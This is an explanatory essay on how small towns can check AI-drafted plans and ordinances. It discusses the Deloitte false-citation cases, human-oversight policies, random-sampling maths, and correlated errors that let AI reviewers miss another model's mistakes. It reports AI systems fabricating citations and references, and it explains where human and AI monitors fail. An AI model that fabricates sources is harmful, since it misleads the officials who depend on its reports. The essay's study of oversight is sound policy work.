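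The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyze computer code. Deloitte also used it to summarize a legal case and complete citations, which it admitted in a letter to the Finance department. The employment department complained that Deloitte had apologized for the errors without telling it that AI had caused them. It demanded back the final payment of A$97,587.11, arguing that the payment had depended on a report of professional quality and that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI.

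Deloitte refunded about 22% of a contract that CFO Dive reports was originally worth about A$440,000. It corrected the references and stood by its findings. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes." According to the letterhead, a professional standards scheme limits the firm's liability.

The department had lawyers, national press coverage and a final payment tied to quality. A village that has paid its consultant in full has much less to bargain with. In 2026, even the province of Newfoundland and Labrador was still "reviewing options related to compensation" for the false citations in its Deloitte report, according to a Canadian Press story on paNOW. Brake (2026) reports in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* that Deloitte helped the province write its response to the news site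 that had exposed the citations.

The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's general AI policy, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), had covered consultants since April 2025. On December 2, ten days after the first story about the Deloitte report, the province's procurement agency added provisions on AI risk to its contract templates, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. New bid forms followed in January. Bidders must now say whether they intend to use AI on the contract, according to a news story reposted in FIPA's *AI hallucinations*.

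A "yes" on the form lets the buyer ask which parts AI will write and who will check them. But if nearly every bidder answers "yes," the form won't help the buyer choose between them. The clause is probably most useful after something goes wrong, because a consultant who answered "no" and used AI anyway has made a false statement to the client. Canada's federal procurement department also requires suppliers to disclose AI use in advance. Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor, argues in Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors* that disclosure is not enough and governments need to be more deeply involved.

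### The AI company's terms

AI companies accept very little responsibility for what their users do with a draft. OpenAI's terms for individual users that took effect in December 2024 warned that output might be inaccurate and required users to check it before using or sharing it. They capped the company's liability at $100 or the fees paid over the previous year, whichever was greater. For an official with a free account, like Kingsland's city manager, the cap would be $100. Some countries' consumer laws override such limits, and large customers can negotiate better terms.

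There is a reasonable case for these terms, since the company doesn't know a town's zoning code or whether a council is about to pass a chatbot's answer into law. But the company influences how often its model guesses when it lacks a fact, and the town has little control over that. Under these terms, the town pays for nearly all the damage from a bad guess.

### Rules that a person must check

Many local governments have responded by requiring a person to verify whatever AI writes. Little Falls, a Minnesota city of about 9,000 people, adopted such a rule on May 4, 2026. Its Policy 95 covers AI use by the city and its vendors, and a staff member told the council it was "absolutely imperative" that a human verify anything produced with AI. This account comes from Citizen Portal's *Little Falls council adopts generative AI policy* (2026), an AI-written summary of the meeting, which carries a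 warning that AI makes mistakes.

At the same meeting, the council updated its grants policy to match federal guidance, which had raised the threshold for a special audit from $750,000 to $1 million in federal grant spending. A city below the new threshold has one fewer outside check, so its own review matters more.

Coates' Canons, from the University of North Carolina, similarly suggests fact-checking and reminding employees that they are individually responsible for their work even if AI helped with it. This is sensible for most town business, because a clerk can verify a meeting notice or a letter to a resident.

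A town with no engineer can't verify an AI-written flood plan in the same way. To actually comply with the policy, it would have to find an engineer, cut the technical parts or do without AI. It is much easier to have the clerk read and sign the plan, which satisfies the policy on paper. If the plan fails, the signature identifies someone to blame, but it did nothing to protect the town.

A better policy would require reviewers to record what they checked, how, and what they couldn't judge. The council would then know before voting that, for example, nobody had verified the flood elevations.

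Small towns may adopt the unrealistic version because they borrow their policies too. Cortez, Colorado, based its eight-page policy on those of Boulder County, San Jose, Boston, Seattle and Washington State, according to The Journal's *City of Cortez adopts AI policy*. A checking rule that works in Seattle, which employs its own engineers and lawyers, may be impossible to follow in a town without them. Coates' Canons warns that many government AI policies contain similar terms and that some of these are impractical. The Canadian town of Claresholm at least recognized that people other than employees use chatbots. Vogt's *Policy on artificial intelligence adopted by town* reports that the town's policy, which a municipal intern presented to the council in August, also covers council members and volunteers.

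### Whether human oversight protects anyone

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 relied on human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

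Green then compared these policies with research on automation bias and how people override algorithms, and concluded that most reviewers can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies also reassure officials, who adopt tools they might otherwise have questioned and blame the reviewer when a tool fails. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

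Instead, Green wants agencies to justify each high-stakes tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

Most of Green's evidence comes from risk scores and similar predictions, which a reviewer can't verify by looking them up. Parts of a written plan are easier to check, much as the medical transcriptionists could check notes against a recording. Green also accepts that better designs could improve oversight, for example by having people make a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's suggestion.

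A village would struggle to carry out Green's alternative. It has no research staff to produce the evidence, and an employee with a free chatbot account may never ask for approval. But a council can still ask what evidence there is that its reviewer would catch a serious error. There is currently almost no evidence that a town clerk would catch one in an AI-written flood plan.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human tends to get the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's main example is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the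 cooling water level, and managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging.

Elish does not claim that the operators made no mistakes, and the idea doesn't excuse everyone who signs a bad document. The Aberdeen lawyers had the training to find the invented cases and the power to keep them out of the filings, so they were not in a moral crumple zone. A clerk would be in one if a manager gave them a free chatbot, a Friday deadline and a rule to verify everything, but no engineer to ask. The manager and council should then bear most of the blame, because they could have changed the deadline or found help.

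In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a July 2026 paper on AI in policing, Relins and Birks go further and question whether an organization can save work with AI and still check its output properly. They contrast general-purpose models with older tools built for one task. An older tool might produce a risk score with a known error rate, and an official could weigh that score against other facts. A language model writes the whole analysis, and to find an error in it, a reviewer has to know the right analysis already or work it out. They argue that the AI adds nothing for a reviewer who already knows the analysis, while a reviewer who has to work it out repeats the work the AI was supposed to save. They conclude that an organization can get the full productivity gain only by relaxing oversight.

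The obvious reply is that checking a plan can take less time than writing one. An expert who already knows what a plan should contain may still save days by not having to type it, and anyone can look up a citation faster than they can write a research review. Suppose a plan takes 40 hours to write, and an engineer can check an AI draft properly in 15. The town gets a real review and saves 25 hours. That is less than the full 40, so the strict form of the argument holds, but it is still a large saving.

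This reply is weakest for a government or organization with little capacity to check the plan, such as a small town. Its clerk might need more than 40 hours to check the same plan, or might be unable to check it at all, so the town would save time only by leaving parts unchecked. But even for a clerk, checking is little obstacle where it is mechanical, as with district names.

Relins and Birks want police forces to stop using these models operationally until researchers can measure how they perform on specific police tasks. They answer the objection that every AI tool involves uncertainty by saying that older tools at least had measured error rates. Small towns lack such measurements too, but a town that paused might go without a hazard plan. The case for a pause is stronger when a document affects someone's liberty than when it helps a town apply for culvert funding.

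### What the EU AI Act covers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are close to meaningful review, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

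The Act's rules for high-risk uses will probably not cover most AI-written plans. The list of those uses includes screening job applicants, grading students and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. It does not include drafting an ordinance, a flood plan or a grant application with a general chatbot. A report on whether a family should keep its benefits might qualify, because the AI would be helping to decide eligibility.

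Article 50 of the Act is more relevant to towns. It requires organizations to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A town whose clerk has read an AI-written flood report may therefore be able to publish it without a label, even if the clerk couldn't judge the engineering. This is close to Green's worry, because the review removes the safeguard of a label without necessarily finding any errors.

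### Labels, prompts and chat logs

Texas also has a disclosure law for government AI, but McKamie describes it as covering systems that interact with the public, such as a chatbot on a city website. The law does not seem to require a label on an ordinance that staff drafted with AI.

Cortez goes further and has employees disclose significant AI assistance. Coates' Canons raises concerns about such rules because it is unclear whether an employee should label a document that began as a chatbot's outline and was rewritten a dozen times, or whether the rule covers internal emails. A label can also count against a document. Coates' Canons cites a 2026 poll in which 57% of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Staff may respond by hiding their AI use. In a 2025 survey that Coates' Canons also cites, 57% of employees had already used AI at work without being open about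 it, such as by presenting its text as their own.

Chat logs, such as Kingsland's, are more informative than a label. But they can't show why the model produced a particular number, so they help explain how a document came about more than why its contents are right.

In North Carolina, prompts and outputs that officials produce in their public duties are public records unless an exception applies, according to Coates' Canons. It recommends that officials use work accounts because a free chatbot's logs may exist only in a browser or a personal account that the government can't easily reach. Cortez tells employees to keep records of their prompts. In Minnesota, the status of prompts and outputs depends on whether the underlying data is public, and cities have to decide case by case, according to the League of Minnesota Cities' *The Minnesota Government Data Practices Act in the Age of AI*.

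Governments can have good reasons to refuse a request for logs. An employee may have pasted a resident's medical details into a chatbot, or a city attorney may have used one to plan a lawsuit. Several of the governments that refused to release logs after the Kingsland request cited legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients.

That defense may be weaker for consumer chatbots. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that privilege did not protect 31 documents a criminal defendant had made with Claude, as McKamie recounts. The judge reasoned that an AI tool is not an attorney and owes no duty of confidentiality, and that the company's privacy policy allowed disclosure to others. A Michigan federal court protected AI materials in a civil case the same month, so the outcome may depend on the tool's terms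 and who directed its use. Neither case involved a city withholding records from a reporter, but an official who pastes a lawyer's advice into a free chatbot may lose the privilege for that advice.

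## Designs that shrink what the principal must check

If nobody in a town can verify a 60-page plan, a rule requiring someone to verify it doesn't help. The town may do better with one of several procedures that leave its clerk, attorney and council fewer things to check, most of which they can understand. Each procedure takes time, and officials in a busy office can end up signing off without doing the checks.

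### Agreeing on aims before there is a draft

Before using a chatbot, a council can agree on one page stating what the plan is for, what the town can't afford or won't accept, and which local facts it must take into account. For a flood plan, members might write that the town has $40,000 a year for drainage, will not force anyone out of a house, and has had water over Mill Road twice since 2019. Members don't need engineering knowledge to write the page, and anyone can later compare a draft with it. Writing it also lets the council make choices that would otherwise be left to the chatbot.

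The best evidence for deciding early comes from academic research. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out social science studies, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In 100 runs the agents worked unsupervised. In another 100, a person had to approve the question and then the method before seeing the final estimates, and then decided whether to publish. The supervised runs also used fixed, reusable code for the data work, while the unsupervised agents wrote their own. Experts who didn't know which setup they were judging found a critical failure in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the supervised ones. Fabrication, such as an invented reference, was the main fault in 21 unsupervised runs and three supervised ones.

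A smaller experiment separated the effects of the two changes, with 20 runs of each kind. Human approval cut the failure rate from 70% to 45% when the AI wrote its own data code, and from 35% to 20% when it used the fixed code. Both changes seem to help, though 20 runs give only a rough estimate.

The 16% figure makes the design look better than it is, because Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the person refused to publish a flawed study, and the unsupervised agents had no way to refuse. The experts found the reasoning about cause and effect credible in only 65% of the supervised runs. The person approving each step also acted as the study's lead researcher, which a town clerk can't do for a flood model. A town can copy the fixed code more easily, by adding up costs in a spreadsheet and taking flood dates from county records instead of asking a chatbot for either.

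A page of aims is useless if any draft plan would satisfy it. Any plan could be said to "improve resilience," but a limit of $40,000 a year would rule some out. The page is also useless if a clerk who is short of time has the chatbot write it.

### Voting on a short list of choices

Most sentences in an ordinance define terms or repeat standard procedure, and a few decide who may do what. A decision list puts those few on a page or two, each with an alternative and its cost, so that the council can vote on them separately. Here is part of one for an imaginary town that wants to restrict building along a creek:

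| Choice | In the draft | Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of new buildings from the creek | 100 feet | 50 feet | Owners of 14 lots can't build at 100 feet, and owners of five can't at 50 |
| Who grants exceptions | The clerk | The council, after a hearing | A hearing adds about a month to each request |
| Sheds already near the creek | Owners remove them within two years | Owners keep them | Removal costs about $1,500 a shed |

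A list of the choices made in a document is meant to keep people from approving it without noticing those choices. In Kingsland, such a list could have included a line about the city manager's power to waive the cooling rule.

The evidence for such lists is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a proposal by Miller that decision-support software should give evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one, so that people reach their own conclusions. The planners in the four-state focus groups wanted something similar. They told Riley and colleagues that they had little information about which actions against hazards were possible, so the researchers designed a database of them. Each entry would have a short description, a price range and an example of a funding source, and the database would emphasize actions that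 poor communities can afford. A clerk could use such a database to find real alternatives without relying on a chatbot.

Whoever writes the list has a lot of power over the result. A clerk who favors the draft can pair each choice with an absurd alternative, or leave out the most controversial choice. As a partial safeguard, someone other than the drafter can search the ordinance for "shall," "must," "may" and every number, and ask about any that the list omits. This takes no expertise, and it would have turned up Kingsland's waiver.

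Separate votes can also produce a package that doesn't work. If a council with $100,000 approves three projects at $40,000 each, it has overspent, even if each decision was reasonable on its own. The council therefore needs a final vote on the whole document.

### Tying claims to sources and assumptions to people

A town can require a source for every factual claim in a draft. If no published source covers a fact, such as whether a fire station is still open, the clerk can record it in a list of assumptions and have a named person confirm it. In a small town, that person might be the road foreman, the fire chief or a council member who farms beside the creek.

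A plain explanation of how a chatbot reached its figures can help readers judge its claims. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two online experiments, each with 90 people, on claims about how visitors used a website. Some participants saw only the claims, some could also see the code behind them, and some could see a plain-language explanation of how the chatbot had reached each figure. When a few of the claims were wrong, people with the plain explanation rated the wrong ones as less accurate than either of the other groups did. When every claim was right, they rated the claims as more accurate than people who had no explanation did.

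Citations can also mislead. In an experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they included citations, even random ones. Trust was lower when people checked the citations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* summarizes work by Kim and colleagues, who found less overreliance on the AI when answers listed sources. The difference may depend on whether readers open the sources. If nobody at town hall does, citations will probably make a bad plan more convincing.

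People are more likely to check if checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than doing the task. A clerk should therefore ask for the page number and the exact sentence, since a link to a 300-page county report still leaves the clerk to find the relevant passage. Short passages also work better. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a study in which eight people checked AI answers about documents such as police reports and legal papers. Without a source passage, they often fell back on keyword searches, but they also struggled with long passages, even when those contained nothing unnecessary.

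The person checking also has to read what the number refers to in the source. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, tested a program that checked only whether a claimed number appeared anywhere in the research records. The program accepted 87% to 95% of the claims that had the wrong source or none. A hurried clerk can make the same mistake by finding $250,000 in the county budget and not noticing that it is for a different bridge.

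It is less clear whether asking reviewers to think about assumptions helps. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, questions about the hidden assumptions in an AI's plan reduced overreliance compared with "what if" questions, but not significantly compared with no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants answered them by choosing from a menu of possible assumptions or guessing at their own. With a register, the task is easier because someone who knows whether the fire station is open only has to say so.

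The register becomes a formality when one person initials every line. A column where signers write how they know a line is true (for example, "drove past on Tuesday") makes it harder for one person to initial them all without lying.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One response to automation bias is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool that requires this when reviewers assess documents such as grant proposals. Once a reviewer has finished an independent evaluation, the tool shows it beside the AI's, marks where the two differ, and gives the passage behind each of the AI's judgments. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a single research paper and did not test whether it helped reviewers catch more faults.

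Trials of the general idea have had mixed results. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to use an AI either from the start of a diagnostic case or only after writing their own answer. Doctors who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85%. The overall difference between the groups was not significant, but doctors who started with the AI did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored about as well as either group did with its help, and the researchers planted no errors in its answers. The trial therefore shows that answering first has little benefit when the AI is usually right, but not how much it protects people when the AI is wrong.

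Everett and colleagues also saw signs that when the doctor pasted an answer in with the case, the AI's supposedly independent analysis followed it. A council that wants a second opinion from a chatbot should keep its members' views out of the prompt.

The experiment closest to a council's work used 393 online participants. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked them to act as city council members and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, in exchange for the city dropping its lawsuits. They had seven documents of uneven quality, including a leaked cost estimate and an advocacy group's pamphlet, and had to write an essay defending their decision. An essay gained points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about their reliability, and lost points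 for errors, repetition and invented facts. These were the average scores:

| Access to a chatbot | With 10 minutes | With 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who worked alone before using the chatbot wrote better essays when they had 30 minutes and worse ones when they had 10. The differences within the 30-minute results are not statistically significant on their own, but the reversal between the two time limits is. With enough time, people with late access also wrote less one-sided essays than people with no chatbot. Some had argued only against the offer, then asked the chatbot for pros and cons and added points in favor of the offer.

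The essay score measures how well people argued, not whether they chose correctly, and the researchers knew of no case in which the chatbot misdescribed a document. Still, the result suggests that members should be required to form a view first only when they have time to do so. If the packet arrives on Friday for a Monday vote, the requirement could make their decisions worse.

*AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three other forcing steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Before council members learn what the draft proposes, they can record how close to the creek they would let people build and why, but they can't usefully record a view on a flood elevation that they have no means of estimating. The step has become a formality if they all write "approve staff recommendation."

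### What random checks can find

A clerk who can't check all 200 claims in a plan can check some at random. Suppose a share *r* of the claims is wrong and the clerk recognizes any wrong claim on checking it. The chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

| Share of claims that are wrong | 10 checks | 22 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | over 99% | 7 |
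| 10% | 65% | 90% | 22 |
| 5% | 40% | 68% | 45 |
| 2% | 18% | 36% | 114 |

Random checks are therefore a quick way to identify a very bad draft. In Tromsø's school report, 11 of the 18 references were false. The chance that three picked at random would all have been real is (7 × 6 × 5) / (18 × 17 × 16), or about 4%, so checking three, perhaps half an hour's work, would have exposed a false one about 96% of the time.

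Random checks are much worse at finding a rare error, however serious it is. If the only error among the 200 claims is a wrong flood elevation, 22 random checks have an 11% chance of including it. The clerk would have to check 180 claims for a 90% chance. Omissions, such as a culvert the plan never mentions, are even harder to find because the clerk picks the checks from claims in the document. The clerk is more likely to notice an omission by comparing the plan with the page of local facts that the council wrote beforehand.

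Even if 22 checks turn up no errors, the town can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 13% of the claims are wrong. If the clerk recognizes only half of the wrong claims, a 10% error rate looks like 5%, and the chance of finding an error in 22 checks falls from 90% to 68%.

It makes sense for the clerk to check every claim that a choice on the decision list depends on, such as the number of lots within 100 feet of the creek, and to check a sample of the rest.

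The town should also decide in advance what happens when a check fails. If 20 claims in a 200-claim plan are wrong, checking 22 at random will find about two of them. A clerk who corrects only those two leaves about 18 in place. Under a stricter rule, the town would return the whole draft after one serious error and check a new random sample from the next draft. The town has to draw each sample with dice or a random number generator, because a drafter who picks the claims will tend to pick the ones with good sources.

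### Shorter documents and decisions that expire

Every method of checking works better on a short document. If a plan had 50 claims instead of 200 and one was wrong, the same 22 checks would have a 44% chance of including it. The planners in the four-state study wanted shorter plans, and suggested letting towns use links and cut down the definitions and descriptions of hazards, which are much the same everywhere. A chatbot can also produce many pages of this material.

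A shorter plan can still need detailed instructions. One participant thought that FEMA's regional template was probably enough for larger places but that small ones needed a more detailed version. If the plan links to a page instead of including the text, that page may change after the council has voted. Moving 40 pages into an appendix doesn't reduce the checking if the town is still bound by them. A town can cut optional material, but only the state and FEMA can reduce their requirements.

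A council can also limit how long a mistake lasts by giving a decision an expiry date. Suppose a fault in an ordinance costs residents $20,000 a year and would otherwise go unnoticed for five years, costing $100,000 in total. If the ordinance expires each year unless the council renews it, and each renewal has a 50% chance of exposing the fault, the expected loss falls to about $39,000. If the council renews the ordinance without reviewing it, residents still lose $100,000, and the town also pays to hold four extra votes.

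Expiry helps only if the council learns something during the trial period. A year without a flood doesn't show whether a flood plan works. Some decisions are also permanent in practice, because a house built under a temporary ordinance remains after the ordinance lapses. And expiry dates can hurt the places with the fewest staff, as the many lapsed hazard plans in the four states suggest. A temporary rule should therefore come with a date on the clerk's calendar and a decision about what applies if nobody acts.

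Staging a project, or starting with a small part and expanding after it has worked, also limits the damage. A town could fund one culvert before committing to ten, or use AI for meeting notices before ordinances. The second of the two Brazilian offices that Gomes studied began with simple, stable tasks and moved to harder ones as staff gained confidence.

### Two Brazilian offices that trained staff and required sign-off

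Gomes's study is one of the few to follow ordinary government offices that used free chatbots under a fixed review procedure. The health department's internal control office adopted the method in 2024. In 2025 Gomes took it to the economic development department's internal control unit, which reviews contracts and spending.

Staff took a 20-hour course in five classes, one of them on the limits, risks and ethics of AI. At the health office, they used a custom chatbot loaded with ten laws, regulations and manuals. They asked it about the law without giving names or case numbers, used it for the legal outline, and then added the facts from the case file themselves, outside the chatbot. The employee who wrote a document reviewed its technical content, and the head of the unit had to approve it. At the second office, the drafter, the drafter's supervisor and the official who signed each reviewed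 the document.

| | Health office, 2023 to 2024 | Economic development office, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average processing time | 17.9 to 14.7 days | 34 to 17 days |
| Cases processed | 1,752 to 1,581 | 256 to 336 |
| Output | 2.77 to 2.78 main documents per case | 66 to 122 technical reports |

The second result is more impressive because the office handled more cases in half the time. At the health office, the number of cases fell by about 10%, which could explain some of the gain in speed. Neither office had a comparison group. In both, Gomes took over as a manager and the staff reorganized their paperwork at about the same time as they adopted AI, and he acknowledges that he can't separate these causes.

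The training and sign-off are sensible, and the study shows that ordinary offices can keep working quickly under them. The main problem for a town deciding whether to copy the review procedure is that the study measures output and can't show whether the reviews were meaningful. Gomes reports no known incidents in either office, but he doesn't give an error rate or say how many faults reviewers caught or how long they spent. The economic development office put 85% more technical reports through its three reviews with the same team. Faster drafting may have left staff more time to review, or they may have reviewed each report less carefully.

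### A procedure for a town with a clerk and a part-time attorney

Suppose the town with the creek has a clerk, a part-time attorney and five council members. It wants a short ordinance with about 40 factual claims, eight of which affect a choice on the decision list. The hours below are estimates, and the council column totals all five members' time.

| Step | Clerk | Attorney | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
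| 1. The council agrees on a page of aims, limits and local facts | 1 | | 2.5 |
| 2. The attorney lists the required legal steps, such as a hearing, and the parts of the town code that apply | | 1.5 | |
| 3. The clerk gives a chatbot both lists and the code, and asks for a short draft with sources and assumptions | 3 | | |
| 4. The clerk checks the eight important claims and 12 of the others at random | 3.5 | | |
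| 5. Two council members who know the creek confirm the assumptions | 0.5 | | 1 |
| 6. The attorney compares the draft with the code and looks for choices nobody has listed | | 2.5 | |
| 7. The clerk writes the decision list and marks whatever nobody could check | 2 | | |
| 8. Each member writes down a view on the choices, then reads the draft and the list | | | 5 |
| 9. The council holds the hearing, votes on each choice and then on the whole | 2 | 2 | 10 |
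| 10. The council reviews the ordinance before it expires after a year | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **14** | **7** | **21** |

Steps 2 and 6 would probably have caught the missing hearing and the wrong district name in Kingsland. The checks in step 4 cover half of the claims. If three of the 32 less important claims are wrong, the clerk has a 77% chance of finding at least one of the errors. If the clerk finds a serious error, the draft goes back to step 3. In step 8, the clerk should first send members the choices without the draft's answers, at least a week before the meeting, because otherwise they can't form their own views.

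At $60 an hour for the clerk and $200 for the attorney, the staff time costs $2,240. If a serious error would cost $50,000, the procedure pays for itself when it lowers the chance of one by about 4.5 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible for an ordinance that restricts what people can do with their land. The procedure would be a waste for a notice about library hours, which the clerk can check by reading it.

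Nobody in this town can judge whether 100 feet is the right distance from the creek. The clerk and attorney can find out whether the number comes from a real source and how many lots it affects, but not how far the water will spread in a bad flood. The decision list should therefore mark the distance as unchecked, so that members don't assume the attorney approved it. If the council has to act before it can find someone to check, it could adopt the 100-foot rule for a year instead of the 50-foot one. This would burden the owners of nine more lots, who would have to wait to build, but the council can shorten the distance later, whereas it can't move houses that were built too close to the creek.

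## Borrowing review from shared staff and other AI systems

The town with the creek needs someone who can estimate how far the water will spread in a bad flood. It may never be able to hire its own engineer, but it could share one with neighboring towns. It could also get a review of the draft from a second AI model the same evening, at almost no cost.

### Sharing people

Small governments already share some expertise. Regional planning organizations employ planners who work for many towns and counties, and in Louisiana one university institute supports hazard planning in nearly every parish. The planners in the four-state focus groups told Riley and colleagues they needed to make better use of regional planning organizations, which suggests some of this help goes unused. Of the 19 participants who answered a survey about FEMA's regional planning template, 16 had not used it or weren't sure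 whether their jurisdiction had.

State agencies can help too, but they may be as short of expertise as the towns. "The state needs as much training as we do," one participant said. Riley and colleagues recorded what planners lacked and wanted but didn't measure how many faults a shared reviewer catches. There is much less evidence on that than on AI reviewers, so the case for sharing staff rests mostly on arithmetic.

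Suppose 30 towns share an engineer who costs $150,000 a year and has 1,500 hours for reviews. Each town pays $5,000 and gets 50 hours, enough for eight documents at about six hours each. In the earlier example, a specialist who reads for six hours catches 70% of serious errors. If chatbots lead every town to send 16 documents instead of eight, the engineer has about three hours for each and catches 45%. At 32 documents per town, the engineer catches about 26%. The councils would still see the engineer's approval on every plan, so they wouldn't notice the decline unless the engineer recorded how long each review took and what it covered.

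An overstretched reviewer will probably use one checklist for every client. That works well for requirements that are the same everywhere. For example, 30 towns can use a shared attorney's list of the steps state law requires before a zoning vote. But the attorney would still have to check each town's code to catch a mistake like Kingsland's wrong district name. A checklist with no question about which road flooded last time will leave the same gap in every town's plan, as a shared draft would.

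Neighboring towns can also review each other's plans, which takes a few hours of a clerk's time. A clerk from the next town may know the same river and has no pride in the draft to protect. But that clerk probably can't judge a flood elevation either, and may be reluctant to criticize a colleague who will review the clerk's own plan next month. Peer review is therefore better for catching local factual errors and obvious contradictions than for checking engineering.

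### Errors that two models share

Suppose an AI draft contains 10 wrong claims. An AI reviewer that misses 30% of them leaves three in the plan. But a reviewer that misses 30% of wrong claims in general might miss 80% of these and leave eight if it shares the drafter's blind spots. A town therefore needs to know how often a reviewer misses this particular drafter's errors, rather than its average miss rate.

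Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if they err independently, and 1 if two equally accurate models always err together. If both models accept the same share p, the reviewer misses p + (1 − p)ρ of the drafter's errors. With p at 30%, the 10 wrong claims turn out like this:

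| Correlation between errors | Drafter's errors missed | Wrong claims left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 0.26 | 48% | 4.8 |
| 0.36 | 55% | 5.5 |
| 0.71 | 80% | 8.0 |

The two middle correlations are real averages from a study by Gorbett and colleagues. They had 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, judge true and false claims, then trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

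Changing families helped less than those figures suggest. With one kind of classifier, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another kind, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two came from different developers, so a town should probably look for an accurate reviewer first and a different developer second. Real drafts may be harder to review than these fixed claims, because a reviewer may share more errors with the model that wrote the draft.

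Two studies from 2025 had already found that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

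Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

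Both studies found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike. Newer models also make fewer mistakes, so the number of mistakes they share may still fall.

Adding more AI reviewers does not solve the problem, because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. A council should therefore not treat approval of a plan by nine chatbots as nine independent opinions.

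### What AI reviewers find in whole documents

A second model can still find errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 64 of the errors. One fresh review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 and missed the other 65. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come as much from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer as from its being a different model. The experiment was small, a program decided which errors counted as found, and some of the records could not be verified.

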